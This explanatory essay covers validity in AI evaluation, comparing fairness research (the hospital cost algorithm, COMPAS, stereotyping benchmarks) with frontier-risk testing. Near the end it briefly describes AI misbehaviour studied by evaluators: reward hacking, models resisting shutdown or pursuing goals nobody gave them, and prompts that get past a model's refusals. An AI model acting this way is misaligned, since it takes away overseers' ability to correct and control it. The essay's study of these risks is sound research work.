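# What an AI evaluation must establish: validity in fairness research and in catastrophic-risk research

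## What validity means, and the two research communities that apply it to AI

An AI evaluation is a test meant to support a claim about an AI system, for instance that it can answer graduate-level chemistry questions or that it treats men and women alike. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim. Psychologists and educational testers have argued over the word for about a century, and two groups of AI researchers have since adopted it. One studies sociotechnical harms, such as discrimination against job applicants, which arise from a system together with the people, institutions and settings around it. The other works on frontier-risk evaluation, testing the most capable models for abilities or tendencies that could lead to mass harm, such as skill at cyberattack.

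Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose chatbot but worries that it might demean some groups of its users and that it could help someone make a pathogen, a microbe that causes disease.

The company collects 10,000 messages from ordinary users, has the chatbot answer them, and asks raters to mark every harmful reply. They mark ten, so the chatbot is 99.9% harmless on this test, but the company still cannot answer either question. If all ten harmful replies went to the 200 messages in one dialect, speakers of that dialect get a harmful reply 5% of the time and nobody else gets one. The test is also close to worthless as evidence about pathogens, because the users may not have included anyone trying to make one. Someone who is trying to make a pathogen is rare and determined, may have training in biology, and will rephrase a request that fails. A second test, in which biologists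 spend weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of the chatbot, would be much better evidence about pathogens, but it would not show how the chatbot talks to people who use the dialect.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Measurement turns a concept into a number or a label by a stated procedure, such as counting the replies that raters mark as demeaning. The concept is often a construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as demeaning treatment or the ability to help make a weapon. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows in their test performance, and AI researchers have since applied the term to machines. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, contrast constructs with criteria, which can be measured directly. For example,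 a tester can directly measure a model's accuracy at arithmetic but not its intelligence.

In statistics, a population is the full set of people, prompts or interactions that a result is supposed to describe, such as all the conversations that Spanish speakers have with the chatbot in a year. The estimand is the exact quantity in that population that the tester wants the score to estimate, such as the gap between Spanish and English speakers in the share of replies that are demeaning. Evaluators often leave the estimand unstated, although it can change the answer a great deal. For example, a chatbot might give a dangerous reply to a certain kind of request 1% of the time. If the estimand is the chance that a single request gets a dangerous reply, the answer is 1%. If it is the chance that someone gets at least one dangerous reply in 100 independent tries, the answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about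 63%.

Validity itself comes in several kinds. Four of them matter most for AI:

- Construct validity: whether a test measures the construct that its makers say it measures. A test for demeaning replies lacks it if the raters mostly react to swear words, since a reply can insult someone politely.
- Internal validity: whether a result is correct for the conditions under which the testers ran the test. A scoring program that mistakes refusals for insults gives a wrong count even for the messages in the test.
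- External validity: whether a result holds outside those conditions. A chatbot that treats its users well in English may not do so in Hausa.
- Consequential validity: whether the effects of using a measurement are acceptable and fit its purpose. If developers improve the score by making the chatbot avoid every mention of disability, disabled users may end up with a worse product than before.

Salaudeen and colleagues also list content validity, which is in doubt when a test misses relevant cases, and criterion validity, which is in doubt when its results diverge from an established standard. A measurement can be reliable, meaning consistent when repeated, without being valid, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high.

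### From valid tests to valid interpretations

In the first half of the twentieth century, testers treated validity as a fixed property of a test that they could express as a statistic. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they judged validity by whether scores correlated with other measures. For example, an employer can check whether a block-stacking test identifies good machinists by correlating scores with later output, without needing to know what the test measures.

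The method fails when no adequate outside measure exists. A committee of the American Psychological Association faced this problem between 1950 and 1954, when it tried to specify what test publishers should investigate, and it introduced the term construct validity as part of its answer. Cronbach and Meehl then explained how such validation works, using the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation supports the claim that the test predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might just as well measure academic ambition.

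A researcher decides between the two readings by asking what else should be true under each. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (in the example, 0.45), with poor thinking under electric shock (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). If it measures ambition, its scores should correlate with vocational aims, and they do not. The construct gets its meaning from this web of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the theory of the construct or in the design of the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a set of questions measures stereotyping, a model deliberately trained on bigoted text should do worse on it, and trivial changes of wording should have little effect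 on the scores.

Some inferences from a test can be sound while others are not, which led Cronbach and Meehl to write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built a unified theory on this idea. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, located validity in the meaning of the scores, which depends on the questions, who takes the test, and the context. He described two threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also reflect something other than the construct. For example, a history exam in difficult English gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of history. Messick regarded this kind of irrelevant difficulty as a major source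 of bias. A test can also be irrelevantly easy for some people, as when they already know the passage in a reading exam. Language model evaluations have the same problem, since the test questions may have appeared in a model's training data.

Messick also included the consequences of testing, but in a limited way. He did not want "consequential validity" to be a separate type, and he denied that a bad social effect alone makes the use of a test invalid. He thought the source of the effect mattered. A group's low scores are a measurement problem if they result from the exam demanding irrelevant reading skill, but a social policy problem if the exam is sound and the group has had worse schooling. Salaudeen and colleagues still list consequential validity as a separate type, which at least makes evaluators consider it.

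Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks the tester to write out the whole argument from the responses to the proposed interpretation and use, with every assumption it needs, and then to judge whether the argument is coherent and complete and its steps plausible. Suppose that the company in the opening example puts 200 virology questions to its chatbot, finds that it gets most of them wrong, and concludes that release is safe. Written out, the argument needs at least these steps:

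1. The graders marked the answers correctly.
2. The 200 questions represent the knowledge that making a pathogen requires.
3. A model that fails written questions would also be of little help in a laboratory.
4. Nobody could get much better answers with cleverer prompts or further training.
5. If the chatbot is of little help with pathogens, the remaining risks of release are acceptable.

The conclusion fails if any one of these is false, and marking the answers more carefully fixes only the first. Even a written-out argument can leave out an assumption. Messick reviewed an earlier example of Kane's, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, and found that Kane had examined seven assumptions but not the scoring model. The test used a total score, so strength in some algebra skills could hide weakness in others.

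Cizek rejects the unified theory. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it in a certain way, and that the confusion has held back both theory and practice. His distinction is useful for AI. Evidence that a model can explain how to culture a virus bears on what a score means, but whether a government should therefore restrict the model also depends on the benefits of release, the other safeguards and who gets to decide. Cizek does not dispute that uses need defending, but he wants the defence to have another name and use other methods. An evaluator who writes out Kane's argument in full will have to support both the meaning of the score and its use anyway.

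Salaudeen and colleagues show what the shift means for an AI benchmark. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. They consider three claims that someone might base on a high score. The score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, from tests that include other fields and open-ended questions. The claim that it has general reasoning ability gets little support, because GPQA covers only some kinds of reasoning, and only in science. They admit that these ratings are subjective, but the score is the same in all three cases, so how well it supports a claim must depend on the claim as well as the test.

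Some AI research still describes validity in the older way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), on attempts to make models misbehave, defines measurement validity as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. This definition is close to construct validity in the list above, but it doesn't cover whether the result holds in other settings or which uses of it are justified.

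### Where the two communities come from

Fairness research in AI inherited much of its problem from educational and employment testing. By the time Messick wrote, testers already had statistical methods for finding exam questions that were harder for one group for irrelevant reasons. They were also bitterly disputing whether to adjust the scores of minority applicants, for example by ranking each person only against others of the same group. Messick thought such adjustments distorted the meaning of the original scores, and wanted psychologists to keep them separate from the assessment itself, whatever their social merits. American discrimination law had forced employers to consider the same questions. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not rely on a test that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate unless the test was related to the job. The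 ruling made validity a legal matter and tied it to a test's effect on an identified group.

The other tradition draws on social science and the humanities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces what it calls AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Researchers in this tradition tend to attribute a failure to a whole system of people and machines that reproduces old inequalities, whereas an engineer might look for a faulty objective in the software. Some also use measurement theory. For example, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a four-level framework for getting from a vague concept to a score.

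In frontier-risk research, the motives and the methods have different histories. Roytburg and Miller trace the motives to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned such worries into a technical agenda that includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Shazeda Ahmed described the AI safety community as an "epistemic culture" with its own terminology and source texts, and with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. She said the community keeps itself going through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*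 (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

Most of the methods are older than that community. The idea of a hostile expert looking for a way in comes from computer security. Knowledge of what an attacker would need and where they would get stuck comes from biosecurity, the effort to keep dangerous organisms out of the wrong hands. Evaluators combine the two in a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with which resources and by which steps. This approach led to two practices that distinguish frontier-risk evaluation. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability during a test. Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards.

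Safety engineering starts from accidents. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method in which engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls the system, and finally look for control actions that could lead to a loss. When asked about deliberate harm, she said that a security framework usually suits it better, though engineers can treat some of it as a failure of control. The method also assumes that engineers know which losses they want to prevent, and they may not know this for an open-ended chatbot.

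These histories left the two sides with different habits. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) contrasts social scientists, who emphasise construct validity, with computer scientists, who care most about robustness and reproducibility, and notes that each may misunderstand the other when they plan evaluations together. The contrast is useful as long as it isn't read as a division of labour, because both sides need construct validity. "Able to help make a pathogen" is as abstract a concept as "demeaning", and a perfectly reproducible test can fail to measure either.

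### How separate they are

Two studies have tried to measure how separate the two communities are. Both sort papers into AI ethics and AI safety. These categories are broader than fairness testing and frontier-risk evaluation, because most of the papers in them are not about evaluation.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. Filtering by keyword and then with a language model left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

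In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller found weaker separation when they shuffled the labels at random or rewired the links. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

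The headline figure of 83.1% needs careful reading because 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. All the percentages in the study fit a calculation with only two labels, so it seems that mixed authors were either left out of the count or assigned to the side they leaned towards. Either way, the figure is little use for understanding the people most likely to work across the divide. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two communities, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When the labels are shuffled, the share is still 52.9%, so most of that concentration is typical of co-authorship networks.

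The study's design also limits what it can show. It leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety work appears. Counting co-authored papers misses researchers who read and use each other's work without writing together, and a different list of keywords would have divided the two groups differently. The study still supports the modest finding that safety and ethics researchers write together much less than chance would predict.

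Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how papers on each side treat the other side's ideas. They sorted 3,536 papers into four categories according to how they handle the divide. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from a collection of AI safety work. That collection included preprints, which the other study did not.

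| Way of handling the divide | What it looks like | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 (0.9%) |
| Disengagement | Not engaging with the substance of the other side's work | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Sharing venues and citing each other while keeping separate agendas | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | Stating the disagreements openly and working together where possible | 59 (1.7%) |

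The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts every paper with low scores for both engagement and integration as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their count includes a paper on image recognition that had no reason to mention the other field. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. On a sample of 272 papers, the two researchers at first agreed with the model only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their judgments where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures are not an independent check. A cruder count also suggests that the fields engage little with each other, since 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers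 never refer to the other field.

Among the 163 papers that do engage, the most common theme in both the ethics and the safety papers is what evidence a safety claim needs. It appears in about three quarters of each group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider a joint account of what evaluations can establish the largest opportunity for work that spans the two fields.

Many people and institutions already belong to both communities, so it is safer to treat the two views as tendencies than as fixed positions. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for more rigorous testing in general. They come from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face and several universities. One of them, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, had earlier told the Stanford workshop about a project in which a sample of 1,000 Americans helped write the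 principles for training a model. His team then tested the model with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and found slightly less bias than in a model trained on the company's own principles.

The two communities also use some of the same arguments. At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a proof by him and Simon Zhuang that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimizes for only some of the things a person cares about will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. Safety researchers use this result to explain why a powerful system with an incomplete goal is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell interpreted the neglected things as the concerns of people the designers had left out, which makes the result an argument for including those people. Valenzuela and Harding report that some in the audience doubted how far it applies to real systems, because the proof assumes that the things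 people care about are independent of one another.

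## The sociotechnical view: measure what a system does to people in a given setting

Many researchers of sociotechnical harms think that a test result means little until the tester has stated what concept was measured, for which people and in what setting. In their view, "this model is 2% biased" has no definite meaning, because a different definition of bias, a different group or a different use could produce another number for the same model. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a medical algorithm that looked unbiased on a standard check but still directed help away from sicker patients.

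### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, companies apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

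The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A tester who looked for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found very little.

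However, the hospital wanted to find patients with great medical needs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

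Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from this kind of mismatch between a construct and the quantity that stands in for it. In the hospital's case, the construct was medical need and the stand-in was cost. They point to several signs of poor construct validity:

- The stand-in included something irrelevant to need, namely how easily a patient could get care.
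- Its relation to race was the opposite of what one would expect from the large health disparities in the United States.
- Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health, which a good measure of need should have predicted.

None of these faults shows up when a tester only checks how well the algorithm predicts cost for new patients, which is how computer scientists usually test a model.

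Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this explanation by training three new algorithms that differed only in what they were trained to predict. They then looked at the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Quantity the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
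| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predict reasonably well by the usual standards, but the last puts almost twice as many Black patients in the top group as the first. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a special fairness technique.

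A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. That would probably make the true gap larger. Laboratory results showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and it assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. This is a harder problem, because Obermeyer and colleagues did not test that assumption. They acknowledge that predicting cost was reasonable for a programme partly meant to save money. The score could therefore be useful for budgeting even if it is a poor way to decide which patients get a nurse.

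### Whose measurements go wrong, and who decides what is fair

Jacobs and Wallach show that these problems arise even for something as simple as height. If measurement errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches a person's true height. But on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. A researcher who collects more profiles will get more precise estimates that are still too high, and will overstate the difference between men and women. Even a perfect measurement of standing height is the wrong one to use when setting the height of a kitchen counter for a cook who uses a wheelchair.

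Developers can easily find some of these faults before anyone gets hurt. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month period starting on the date of the claim. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and lose benefits as a result. The developers could have found this fault by recalculating the same person's income with different starting dates, which is a simple check of reliability.

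Other disputes remain even when everyone agrees on the data. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

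Both could be right. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, which satisfies Northpointe's standard. But the program wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who do not reoffend (20 of 50), and only 10% in the second (8 of 80). Several researchers have proved that a program like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

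Jacobs and Wallach conclude that this debate appeared to be about mathematics but was really about values. They call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Testing can't show which idea is correct, but testers can say which one they used, so that the people the system affects can object. COMPAS also counts someone as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years. Arrests depend on policing as well as crime, so even if everyone agreed on a definition of fairness, they would still need to question the data.

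### From a vague concept to a number

Jacobs and Wallach mostly discuss systems that produce a score for each person. Chatbots are harder to evaluate because they produce open-ended text. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain in detail the four-level framework they proposed in 2024, which they adapted from work by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Their main example is a test of how much a chatbot demeans social groups.

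Testers start with the *background concept*, which includes everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group. They narrow it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition based on things they can observe. They might consider only women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text as text that dehumanises or offends these groups, or otherwise threatens their security or dignity. This definition is still too vague for testers to count examples, but they can use more specific patterns from research in linguistics and social psychology, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals.

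Each pattern then becomes an indicator, a variable that records how many times the pattern occurs in a reply. A reply's score is the sum of these counts. For example, a reply that compares disabled people to animals once and to objects twice scores 3. The total for the set is the sum of all the replies' scores.

The testers still have to decide who will do the counting. The annotators are part of the *measurement instrument*, along with their instructions and the procedure for adding up their answers. Sociolinguists know how to recognise linguistic patterns, members of the groups may notice things that outsiders miss, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. All of them need examples and counterexamples of each pattern, and a trial run to find out where they disagree. A language model could also do the job, but it would need the same scrutiny. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025)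 uses Jacobs and Wallach's account of validity to examine language models that serve as judges.

Finally, the testers apply the instrument to a set of replies to get the *measurements*. They have to choose which replies to collect and which larger population the replies should represent. Adcock and Collier's framework doesn't cover these choices, and Wallach and colleagues address them separately.

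The testers should then look for mistakes at every level, including in the definition. Wallach and colleagues use seven kinds of validity for this, following Jacobs and Wallach. In the demeaning-text example, each could reveal a different fault:

| Kind of validity | What the testers check | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and the procedure look reasonable | The patterns leave out common slurs |
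| Content | Whether the patterns cover the concept, and whether the instrument follows the definition | The list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", or a bug leaves one pattern out of the total |
| Convergent | Whether the scores agree with those from another validated instrument | A classifier trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from measurements of other concepts | The scores merely track how hostile or negative the text is |
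| Hypothesis | Whether the scores fit what researchers already know | High-scoring replies do not attract more complaints from users |
| Predictive | Whether the scores predict related facts outside the test's definition | The scores do not help predict which users' messages mentioned the groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements | Developers suppress replies that would help disabled people write about their own lives |

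Separating the definition from the instrument makes it easier to locate a fault. If annotators and a classifier look for the same patterns and disagree, at least one of them is probably miscounting. If they use different definitions, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the counting or both. The separation also lets people without technical training challenge the definition. A disabled reader can object that "inspirational" is missing from a list of patterns, but would have trouble finding the omission in a classifier's code.

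The framework does not guarantee a good test. In the example, adding up the counts gives an offhand comparison to furniture the same weight as a call to treat people like animals. The testers could assign different weights, but they would have to defend them. Wallach and colleagues also admit that nobody can say exactly when a measurement is valid enough, though they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. The framework does force testers to make such choices openly, so anyone who uses the score can see what they chose.

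### When the makers of a test leave out the definition

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had documented the results in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, an audit of four datasets used to test for stereotyping. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities a language model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a contrasting one. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a program relies on gender stereotypes to identify the person a pronoun refers to, for example by matching "she" to the nurse rather than the doctor.

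The auditors found problems with both the concepts and the sentences. Some items did not express a meaningful stereotype, and others treated any sentence without the stereotype as its opposite. In some pairs, the two sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, so a model could treat them differently for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Other pairs compared groups that do not form a sensible contrast, or contained spelling and grammar mistakes. Depending on the dataset, between 0% and 58% of the tests had none of the problems on the auditors' list.

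The scores were poor evidence of whether the models had stereotypes. Wallach and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs to their broad definitions of a stereotype, which left crowdworkers to rely on their own ideas. For example, one worker might think that a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype, while another might not.

The audit is now five years old and developers have newer tests, but the older tests had a long influence. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, describe how researchers took Winogender and WinoBias, which were built only to test how systems interpret pronouns, and used them as general tests of social bias in large models. Tests of image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, later paired genders with occupations in the same way. As general tests of bias, all of these suffer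 from what Messick called construct underrepresentation, meaning that they cover too little of the concept. Even a test that covered all of it might not predict how a model treats people in use.

### Adding the people and the institutions

Even a better count of demeaning phrases would describe only a model's output. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation, each adding more context. The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each component of a dangerous machine and treat the combined results as a test of the whole. That worked badly for complex systems of software and people, where accidents can happen even when no part has failed.

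At the *capability* layer, evaluators test the model and its technical parts, including its training data and filters. At the *human interaction* layer, they study what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes. At the *systemic impact* layer, they study its effects on larger systems, such as a hospital, a labour market or the environment.

Misinformation shows why all three matter. A capability test can show how often a chatbot makes false statements, but not whether anyone believes them. That depends on who is reading, what they are trying to do, and whether the product labels its text as AI-generated. An experiment with users can test whether they believe the statements, but it can't show whether the chatbot will damage public knowledge, which also depends on whether people have trustworthy institutions to check facts with. Some effects are so small for each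 user that they are visible only across a whole society, and others appear only after months of use.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and some methods belong to more than one. In adversarial testing, people try to make a system misbehave. This measures what the model can produce, but Weidinger and colleagues point out that the testers' experience also shows how hard it would be for a malicious user to misuse the system. The framework therefore includes much of what frontier-risk evaluators do. Under the framework, their results count as early signs of possible harm, and conclusions about actual harm also require evidence about people and institutions.

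### What existing tests leave out

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, and found three gaps:

- **Coverage.** Several kinds of harm had few tests or none, including harms to people's autonomy and to the environment. Popular subjects had narrow tests. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% covered bias about binary gender and occupation. Several tests of discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour, and ignored traits such as disability, age and religion.
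- **Context.** Most evaluations examined capabilities, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact.
- **Modality.** About three quarters of the evaluations tested text. Only four tested audio, and none tested video.

Rauh and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, followed this with a more systematic review of more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, and found the same gaps. Weidinger and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper on evaluation science that fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of human interaction with AI, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. These shares don't measure quality, and one careful study in a hospital may be worth more than dozens of automated benchmarks. The search also covered only publications in English. Even so, these limits can't easily explain such a large imbalance.

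*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence of the coverage gap. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, drawn from searches between July and October 2025. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But outsiders cannot reliably report on matters such as where the training data came from, and developers said in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help with sales or legal compliance.

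Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how someone deploys a model, so their survey cannot show whether the context gap has closed. The figures of 6% and 10% are three years old, so the balance may have changed. Their reason for excluding these effects also suggests why the gap may be hard to close. The company that builds a general model often cannot design the right test because it knows too little about the hospitals, schools or offices that will use the model.

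### The charge against testing a model alone, and the reply

Sociotechnical critics of frontier-risk evaluation argue that a model tested alone differs from the system people use. People use a product with filters, instructions and an interface, at work or at home, often with other people involved. These surroundings can make a dangerous capability harmless, as when a filter blocks the answer. They can also cause harm, as when a filter removes more text by or about some groups than others, or when users trust a fluent answer too much. Rauh and colleagues add that without context, testers can measure only the harms they have already thought of, and have little basis for deciding what score is good enough.

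Doctors made the final enrolment decision for most patients scored by the hospital algorithm, but they did little to correct for the low scores it gave sicker Black patients. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. Testing the algorithm alone could not have shown how little the doctors' judgement would change the outcome, and a tester might have wrongly expected them to notice the problem.

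Frontier-risk researchers can reply that this kind of evidence often comes too late. Obermeyer and colleagues could study the algorithm because a hospital had already used it on thousands of patients, and they published their results four years after their data ended. The company could still change its algorithm then, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has started a pandemic. Some sociotechnical harms also go undetected in every test before release. Weidinger and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a national database helped reveal it, and the authorities then adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

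Evidence from real settings also covers only a few of the settings where AI is used. The hospital study concerned one algorithm with one purpose, while people use a general chatbot for tasks as different as homework and legal advice. Even Weidinger and colleagues, who want more testing in real settings, concede that case-by-case approaches rarely scale. Findings sometimes carry over to new settings, as the manufacturer's replication shows, but there the algorithm did the same job for similar patients.

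Rare disasters pose the most serious difficulty. Suppose that each conversation with a chatbot has the same small probability *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no disaster in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A company that sees no disaster in a million conversations can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. At a billion conversations a year, that bound allows for up to about 3,000 disasters annually. The calculation also understates the risk from deliberate attacks, since the early users may not include any attackers.

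Weidinger and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that evaluators can measure real-world performance without waiting for harm. Drug companies test in stages before they expose vulnerable patients, and aircraft makers use simulations before anyone flies. AI evaluators can likewise run controlled experiments with users before release. But these experiments include even fewer interactions than ordinary use, so they cannot put a low upper limit on the probability of a rare disaster either.

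If experts in a capability test try as hard as any attacker could and still cannot get useful help with a pathogen from a model, it matters much less who will use the model or where. The setting is still important if the experts succeed, or if an attacker might try something they did not.

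## The frontier-risk view: find the upper limit of dangerous ability

Frontier-risk evaluators want to know the most harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. They worry more about a test that makes a model look too safe than about one that makes it look too dangerous, because a company that misses a dangerous ability may release the model without safeguards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, sets out much of the reasoning behind this approach. The paper is about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

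### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. A model may be able to write a working cyberattack and still refuse every request for one. Evaluators measure capability with tasks such as finding flaws in software. They measure propensity by looking at how a model uses its abilities, for instance whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals nobody gave it.

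As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (acts on aims its developers did not intend). The rule sets propensity aside at first, partly because good behaviour can be easier to undo than ability. A user may find a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, and someone who steals the model can retrain it.

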